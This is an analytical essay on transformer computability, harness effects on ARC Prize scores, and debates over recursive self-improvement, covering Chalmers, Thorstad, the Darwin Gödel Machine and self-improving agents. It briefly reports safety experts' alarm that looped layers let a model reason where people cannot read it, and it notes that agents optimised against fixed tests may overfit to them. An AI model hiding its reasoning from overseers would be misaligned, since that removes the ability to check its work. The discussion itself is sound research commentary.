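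A transformer can simulate a Turing machine if its chain of thought is long enough. At each step, the transformer writes a token that records the machine's new state, the symbol the machine just printed and the direction it moves. To find the symbol on the current square, the transformer uses attention to add up the past moves to get the machine's position, then to find the machine's last visit to that square. If the machine has never been there, the transformer reads the symbol from the original input. It then computes the next step in one more pass.

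The length of a transformer's chain of thought determines which problems it can solve. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with about log n bits per number and chains of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems in P. As far as anyone knows, P doesn't include finding the shortest tour of n cities, which would need a much longer chain. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* reports that with no limit on the chain's length, even transformers with hard attention can compute anything a Turing machine can.

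*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves a counterpart to the time hierarchy theorem, showing that longer chains of thought let transformers solve more problems. The proof pads problems with blank tokens. This makes the input longer, so a chain that was very long for the original input is only moderately long for the padded one. If some modest increase in the number of reasoning tokens never helped, padding would imply that larger increases never help either. But a large enough increase must help, so modest increases must sometimes help too. The method requires at least as many reasoning tokens as input tokens.

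No real model meets all these assumptions. Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in 2021 that transformers can be Turing-complete, but they assumed numbers of unlimited precision and noted that the result fails for fixed precision, which real models use. Real models can also read only a limited amount of text at once. A model with 200,000 possible tokens and room for a million of them can read about 10⁵³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different full-length texts. A model that keeps no other memory is therefore a very large finite automaton.

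### Memory outside the model

Like a laptop, a language model gets closer to the Turing level if someone adds memory. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), Dale Schuurmans connected an existing Google model to an external memory and used them to simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, without changing the model's weights. A simple program fetched text from the memory, gave it to the model as a prompt, and stored the model's output.

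The result requires unlimited memory and a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but not much intelligence. The machine has at most 30 combinations of state and symbol, so Schuurmans could check the model's response to each one, and a lookup table could have replaced the model. The universality comes from attaching a tape to a finite controller, as it did for the robot that makes its own paper.

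### Loops inside the model

Engineers can also give a transformer more steps without having it write anything, by running the same layers several times before it picks a token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built a language model with a block of layers that can repeat as often as the user wants.

In theory, loops can save a lot of time. Suppose the cups change places a million times. One pass can combine swaps 1 and 2 into one rearrangement, swaps 3 and 4 into another, and so on, all in parallel. Each later pass combines the results in pairs. After about 20 passes, a single rearrangement remains, whereas the written method above takes a million steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites theorems that looped transformers can do any fixed, non-random computation that a chain of thought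 can do in the same number of steps, and more when the number of steps grows only as fast as log n.

By contrast, *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) studies transformers that receive extra blank tokens. These tokens let the model do more work in parallel but add no sequential steps, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers and only polynomially many blank tokens stays inside TC⁰.

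Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra uses loops (repeated layers), and that AI safety experts were alarmed because people can't read reasoning that happens inside the model. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited Astra's use of loops. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that repeated layers add computation between tokens just as ordinary layers do, and that a bigger model would have a similar effect.

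The theorems support him if the number of loops has a fixed limit. A model that runs 50 layers four times counts as having 200 layers, and it stays inside TC⁰ in a single pass. Researchers believe it moves to a higher class only if the number of loops grows with input length. It stays at M2 in both cases.

### One model with two harnesses

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a task, for example by sending it the current state of a game and carrying out the move it chooses. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies, lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations to fit the model's context window.

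| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The best run with the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000, and the best run with the Standard harness cost about $26,000. On games that Astra solved under both, it used about half as many tokens with the Provider Adapter because it didn't have to keep rediscovering what it had already worked out.

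Other models show the same pattern. OpenAI had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in July by switching on the same two features. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with the company's own harness, compared with the model's published score of 30.16 percent. Strands Agents reported this result itself, so it is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's.

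Astra seems to be the same type of machine with the Provider Adapter as with the Standard harness. The weights are the same, and both harnesses let information pass from one request to the next. If the notes could grow without limit and Astra used them perfectly, the system would be Turing-level even with the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter preserves more of what Astra has worked out, which makes a large difference within the time and memory the test allows.

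A score measures a model and its harness together. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, so the model itself had also improved a great deal.

### Architecture as type

Engineers often use "type" to mean a system's architecture, meaning what its parts do and how they fit together. Some researchers think today's language models are the wrong type in this sense. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He wants to build systems around a *world model*, which predicts how a situation would change after each possible action, so the system can compare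 plans before it acts.

One of LeCun's arguments is that a model which writes one token at a time will accumulate errors. If each token has an independent chance e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that n tokens all stay on course is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If the error rate per token, e, is one in a thousand, the chance of a correct answer is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and about one in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. But the calculation assumes that the model can never recover from a mistake. A model that writes a program can run it, read the error message and correct the code. Systems that finish many of METR's longest tasks usually write far more than 10,000 tokens, so most of their mistakes can't be causing failure.

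Marcus puts more weight on *symbolic* components, which follow explicit rules, like a calculator or proof checker. He thinks much of the recent progress probably comes from giving models code interpreters, verification tools and harnesses, and he sees this as vindicating *neurosymbolic* AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods. Hegelich and colleagues also call for a change of architecture, proposing that agents need a lasting external memory.

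Astra's results partly support Marcus, because software outside the model raised its best score by 37 points. But the software did this mainly by keeping Astra's reasoning available, not by adding explicit rules about the games. Nor does the software account for Astra's much higher score than Sol's on the Standard harness. That difference doesn't show that making models bigger is enough, though, since Astra may differ from Sol in architecture as well as size.

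Astra also built some of the missing components itself. It took notes on the games in a compact algebraic shorthand, recording objects, rules and plans. ARC Prize calls these notes symbolic world models. In another test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols. It used a fourth program to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

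LeCun and Marcus could reply that this only works because the games are simple. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. A system that can model a maze from a few dozen moves might still be unable to predict what happens when someone drops a glass or changes a tax law.

LeCun and the supporters of language models disagree about which architecture can learn such things from a realistic amount of data and computing power, not about tiers. A world model on an ordinary chip is at M2, and a transformer with enough external memory could run the same program, though perhaps extremely slowly. If LeCun is right, language models will stop improving before they reach human-level intelligence, and further progress will need a different design. But a language model could in principle write the code for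 that design, which it can't do for a halting oracle.

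## How far self-improvement within one tier could go

A language model might be able to write the code for a better AI and still never get far beyond its makers. Improvement can go a long way within M2 only if M2 contains systems far more capable than people and AI systems can reach them largely through their own work. The theory of computation doesn't settle either point. Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis, which holds that better systems are proportionately better designers.

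### Gains that shrink

In his reply, Chalmers restates the thesis as the claim that, among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If AI₀ can build a system δ more intelligent than itself, that system can build one that is δ more intelligent again, so the steps never get smaller.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott thought the argument failed here. In *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012), he objected that if each increase is exponentially smaller than the one before, the series approaches a limit. Walsh makes the same point with a system whose every gain is half the last one. If its intelligence starts at 1 and the first gain is 1/2, the total is

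1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …

At every stage, the total falls short of 2 by exactly the size of the last gain, so the system's intelligence never doubles, however many generations of self-improvement it goes through.

Chalmers answers that McDermott overlooked the definitions, which require each system to exceed the one before by at least a fixed amount, δ. Walsh's series of shrinking gains doesn't meet that condition, so it isn't a counterexample to the reasoning.

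The answer is correct, but a definition can't enable any machine to build such a successor. Chalmers and anyone else who uses his argument must defend the premise that each AIₙ can produce an AIₙ₊₁ that is better by at least δ. A critic only has to give reasons for doubting it. Chalmers accepts that McDermott could attack this premise instead. He calls the proportionality thesis the key issue, regrets that none of the commentators focused on it, and admits he has no "knockdown argument" that AI++ is possible.

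Gains can also shrink while their total grows without limit. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually passes every number, but passing 10 takes 12,367 terms and passing 100 takes about 1.5 × 10⁴³. A machine that improved like this would have no ceiling but would never produce an explosion, because Chalmers's premises allow decades for each stage and later gains would take far too many generations.

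### Reasons to expect room above us

Chalmers thinks there is room for improvement mainly because evolution has explored very little of what computation can do. McDermott had said it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if the two were even close.

Chalmers also doubts that a single method would take AI to AI++. Engineers who improve a design by small changes can reach a point where no small change helps, even though better designs exist. He expects more intelligent systems to reach those designs by inventing new methods. Whether they can depends on how the good designs are distributed among all possible ones, which nobody knows.

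Even without better algorithms, speed and numbers might be enough for AI to far surpass humans. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years, and he thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. Bringsjord would call it merely fast, but that wouldn't make it any easier to compete with.

A schoolteacher in one of Chalmers's audiences raised the most difficult case for the proportionality thesis. A superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Since teachers also teach teachers, a superteacher could teach even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. None has happened. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better teachers, and that the capacity of the brain may cause diminishing returns.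 An AI designer could escape the second limit, since it can replace the learning system as well as the lessons. But the example shows that an argument of Good's form can be persuasive and still fail because no proportionality thesis holds.

### Hard problems and extendible methods

McDermott based another objection on two classes of problems, P and NP. P contains the problems that programs can solve in at most nᵏ steps. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can *check* a proposed solution that quickly. One NP problem is whether a driver can visit n cities and return home in under 1,000 kilometres. Anyone can check a proposed route by adding up the distances, but nobody knows a way to find one in nᵏ steps. The problem is *NP-complete*, meaning that a fast solution to it would give a fast solution to every problem in NP. P would then equal NP, which most computer scientists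 think is false.

McDermott called a method extendible if it produces a series of programs that each solve every case of an NP-complete problem up to some size in polynomial time, with the size growing at each step. If the steps were also quick, we could solve the traveling salesman problem for any number of cities by running the method until it produced a program that covered that number. So if P and NP differ, no method with quick steps is extendible in this sense.

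In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon agreed that P and NP probably differ, but replied that an intelligence explosion only requires a program to improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. They pointed out that the program wouldn't have to solve every case of an NP-complete problem, which humans can't do either. Muehlhauser later reported that McDermott agreed with this rebuttal.

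McDermott also complained that Chalmers hadn't shown any existing method to be extendible enough. Chalmers answers that he needs extendibility only for the step from AI to AI+, and that a small, finite amount would be enough. His argument for the much larger step from AI+ to AI++ uses the proportionality thesis instead.

Hard problems still limit how much a better machine gains. If a machine can find the shortest tour of 35 cities in a day using the Held–Karp method, a machine a thousand times faster can handle 45 cities in a day, and another thousandfold increase in speed would add only about 10 more.

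### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this pattern is common and that people who expect an intelligence explosion haven't addressed it. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He doesn't say such growth is physically impossible, but he thinks a claim this unusual needs unusually strong evidence.

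His main evidence is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded over 40 drugs approved by the American regulator, but by the 2000s it yielded fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies put more money and people into semiconductor research, whose productivity fell eighteenfold.

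Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problems, not from who works on them. He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. New chips need mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build however clever the designer is. Transistors also have little room left to shrink, because the best are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

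Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, researchers applied exponentially more computing power over time and got roughly linear improvements. The transistor count of the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown as fast, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would accept.

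These arguments weaken the one historical example Chalmers gave in support of the proportionality thesis. To show that a small difference in design ability can make a large difference in what people design, Chalmers compared Turing, who designed the computer, with an average person, who designed "nothing of importance". Thorstad raises two objections, and I think both succeed. The first is that the example comes from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high. The second is that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and none of them designed the computer.

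### What the figures leave open

The finding about chess and Go depends on the scale. Strength in both games is measured in Elo, where a 400-point lead means that the stronger player scores about ten points for every one the weaker player scores, and an 800-point lead means about a hundred. So a steady rise in Elo means an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Walsh, a sceptic himself, points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes merely linear when measured on a logarithmic scale.

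Thorstad invites his opponents to name a performance measure that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizon now looks like a good candidate. But AI companies also increased their spending very quickly while the time horizon rose, so the trend doesn't show that intelligence can grow without a matching growth in resources.

Diminishing returns mean that the same research effort produces less and less progress. The most important reply is that the effort grows if AI systems do the research, because each improvement makes the researchers better, faster or more numerous. Growth then depends on whether research speeds up more quickly than the problems get harder.

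In a simple model, each doubling of capability multiplies the speed of research by s and the amount of research needed for the next doubling by d. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes d/s years, the one after that (d/s)² years, and so on. Ten doublings make a system about a thousand times as capable.

| d/s | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years |
| 1 | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 16 years |
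| 1.5 | 113 years |
| 2 | 1,023 years |

When d/s is one half, the successive doublings take 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … years. This is Walsh's series again, but here it supports the other side, because infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Something would intervene before then. Thorstad cites a model that predicted an infinite world population by 2026, whereas demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

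When d/s is greater than 1, returns diminish and capability rises more and more slowly, but still without limit. Chalmers's "within decades" would be compatible with a value of 1.1 but not with a value of 2.

Thorstad's semiconductor figures give a rough value for d in one field. One doubling every two years makes about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. The effort per doubling rose eighteenfold over that period, which is only about 14 percent more each time. If AI research were similar, self-improvement would accelerate whenever a doubling of capability sped up research by more than 14 percent. But AI research may be harder than semiconductor research, as drug research evidently is, and nobody has a unit in which "twice as capable" means the same thing at every level.

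### Getting better at a task and getting better at learning

Walsh thinks one of the strongest objections is that doing a task well is different from being able to improve at it. A program that learns to recognise speech doesn't improve its learning algorithm by doing so. When he wrote, people had made all the advances in such algorithms. People also find it much easier to learn to do better at a particular task than to learn to learn better in general.

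Walsh adds that the difficulty of further improvement may grow as fast as the ability to deal with it. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called this the "complexity brake". He argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system such as the mind, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. Walsh also suggests that intelligence itself may have limits, much as primates with brains of our size seem to manage only 100 to 250 stable relationships. He sees no reason to think people are near such a limit, but little reason to think it must lie far above us.

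Walsh's observation about learning algorithms is out of date. Lu describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system announced in 2025 in which a language model proposes changes to programs and automatic tests select among them. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve improved algorithms and infrastructure used in training AI. These improvements make later models cheaper to produce, so the loop Walsh thought was missing exists. His distinction still matters, because a system can contribute to AI research without making the next contribution easier.

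### How much of AI research AI now leads

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figures come from rating the company's work by how much of it Claude handles, and Claude still works under human supervision when it "leads." Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, so the result depends partly on how well Claude can judge its own role.

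In the same month, Anthropic reported in the system card it published with Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. This is consistent with the rating, which concerns who does the work rather than how fast it advances.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks shows how both can be true. Suppose a research project consists of tasks done one after another, and the 26 percent led by Claude took no time. The other 74 percent would take as long as before, so the project would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace this way, Claude would have to make half the work instantaneous. Real research is more complicated, since teams work in parallel and may give Claude tasks they would otherwise have skipped. But Claude can clearly lead a large share of the work and bring a much smaller gain in speed.

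Checking AI-written code is one of the slow parts of self-improvement. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic's developers use AI to write more than 80 percent of their code, but have to check it line by line because it too often contains errors. People still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

Economists ask whether the gains feed on themselves, as they do in the model above when s is greater than d. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham and colleagues judged the feedback loops "not currently strong enough". A rise in the share of work that AI leads wouldn't by itself refute this, because their judgement is about the strength of the loops. It also applies only to the present. The share of work that Claude leads rose more than 26-fold in six months, and next year automation may remove a bottleneck that holds research back this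 year.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Company-wide figures mix the work of AI systems with that of thousands of people. Experiments on agents that rewrite their own code show the AI's contribution more clearly, though on a much smaller scale. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent. It consisted of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a small program that gave the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeated these steps 80 times:

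1. It picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studied the logs of its own test results and proposed a new feature for itself.
3. The parent wrote that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tested the new agent on coding tasks, and added it to the archive if it ran and could still edit code.

Keeping the archive meant a bad change didn't end a line of development. In the best agent's lineage, scores fell below the parent's at iterations 4 and 56 and then recovered.

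On SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real software projects, the agents' score rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The changes were sensible engineering. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of the whole, replace a single passage of text, and have a model choose the best of several attempts at a task.

The researchers also tried the evolved agents in settings other than the ones they had evolved in.

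| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Most of these gains are too large to come from tricks that work on only one test. The last row is weaker evidence, because the agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the agent evolved on SWE-bench itself. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) warns that repeated optimisation against one fixed set of tests may encourage changes that suit those tests but don't transfer.

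The agents never changed the language model's weights and couldn't alter the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. People chose the benchmarks. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues don't know whether a longer run would have kept improving. They say the frozen model limits what the system can do, and leave it to future work to let agents train a new one.

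### Why the fixed parts matter

Lu (2026) used a small experiment in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* to distinguish faster searching from a wider range of possible solutions. Each program in the experiment had eight inputs, each 0 or 1, and seven gates arranged in a tree. Each gate could be AND, OR or XOR (which outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1). An agent had to set the gates so that the program matched a target, and a checker indicated whether it had succeeded.

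With all seven gates open to change, there were 3⁷ = 2,187 possible targets. Two agents could reach exactly the same targets. One tried the settings in order and needed 1,094 checks on average. The other received an input that its last attempt got wrong and skipped every setting that failed on an input it had already seen, so it needed only 10.4 checks on average.

When the agent could change only the four gates nearest the inputs, 81 targets remained reachable, and better searching could not add another. One unreachable target outputs 1 if the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are all 1. For the input 11110000, it should output 1. AND, OR and XOR all turn two 0s into a 0, so the right half of the tree outputs 0 however its gates are set. The top gate is fixed at AND, so the whole program outputs 0. Once the agent could change the top gate, it could reach this target.

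The experiment used no language model, and nobody can calculate the Darwin Gödel Machine's ceiling this way. Still, an agent that can edit its tools but not its model may similarly stop improving because of what its designers left fixed, long before it approaches a limit of M2.

### Inherited changes and better successors

An agent can rewrite its own improvement procedure without making it any better, but an intelligence explosion requires improvers that are better. Lu cites Yi Duan and colleagues' *The Last AI Built by Humans* (2026), among other work on systems that modify their improvement mechanisms, and treats whether such systems work in practice as a separate empirical question. The review *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its scale for grading evidence. A system reaches one level when later versions inherit a change to the improvement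 process, and the next only when tests verify that the changed improver produces greater gains.

Researchers can check whether a new improver is better than the old one by giving both the same starting agent and resources, then running independent tests on what they build. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly requires a successor to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a greater improvement with the same resources. Reaching a given score faster doesn't count, because that score may have become easy to reach even though the next improvement is no easier to make.

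The Darwin Gödel Machine meets part of this standard. In a control run, the original agent made all the changes, even after better agents had emerged. That run's gains tapered off quickly, and the full system finished with higher scores. This suggests that some of the later agents were better at improving agents. But the final scores came from the same kind of coding tests that guided the search, and the agents' ability to improve other agents wasn't compared on new tasks.

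Coding is also a favourable case, because an agent that gets better at writing code gets better at the skill it needs to rewrite itself. *Hyperagents* (2026), which describes a later version of the system, points out that this doesn't generally hold elsewhere, since an agent might learn to grade mathematics or review papers without getting better at modifying programs. The later version can therefore edit the procedure it uses to change itself, and it outperformed the original in coding, reviewing papers, designing rewards for robots and grading mathematical proofs.

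*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports a more direct comparison using another system, SpecRSI. When the original improver and an updated one were run on the same starting material, the updated one produced a gain of 6.9 percentage points and the original produced 5.7. This is modest evidence that the updated improver was better, although the rule for updating it was fixed and some other comparisons in the study involved unequal training costs.

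Other results are less encouraging. *Dalek* (2026) describes STOP, an early program that uses a language model to improve code and then improves its own improver the same way. Average performance rose from one round to the next with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models, so whether the loop helps can depend on the model people supply. *Dalek* also reports a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues of agents that automatically improve the software around a model. Given equal feedback and computing budgets, the agents didn't consistently beat simply letting the original system use more computation on each task, and their gains carried over only partly to new tasks.

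SpecRSI compared one improver with its updated version. A fixed δ would require each later update to gain at least as much, and testing that would take a much longer series of comparisons.
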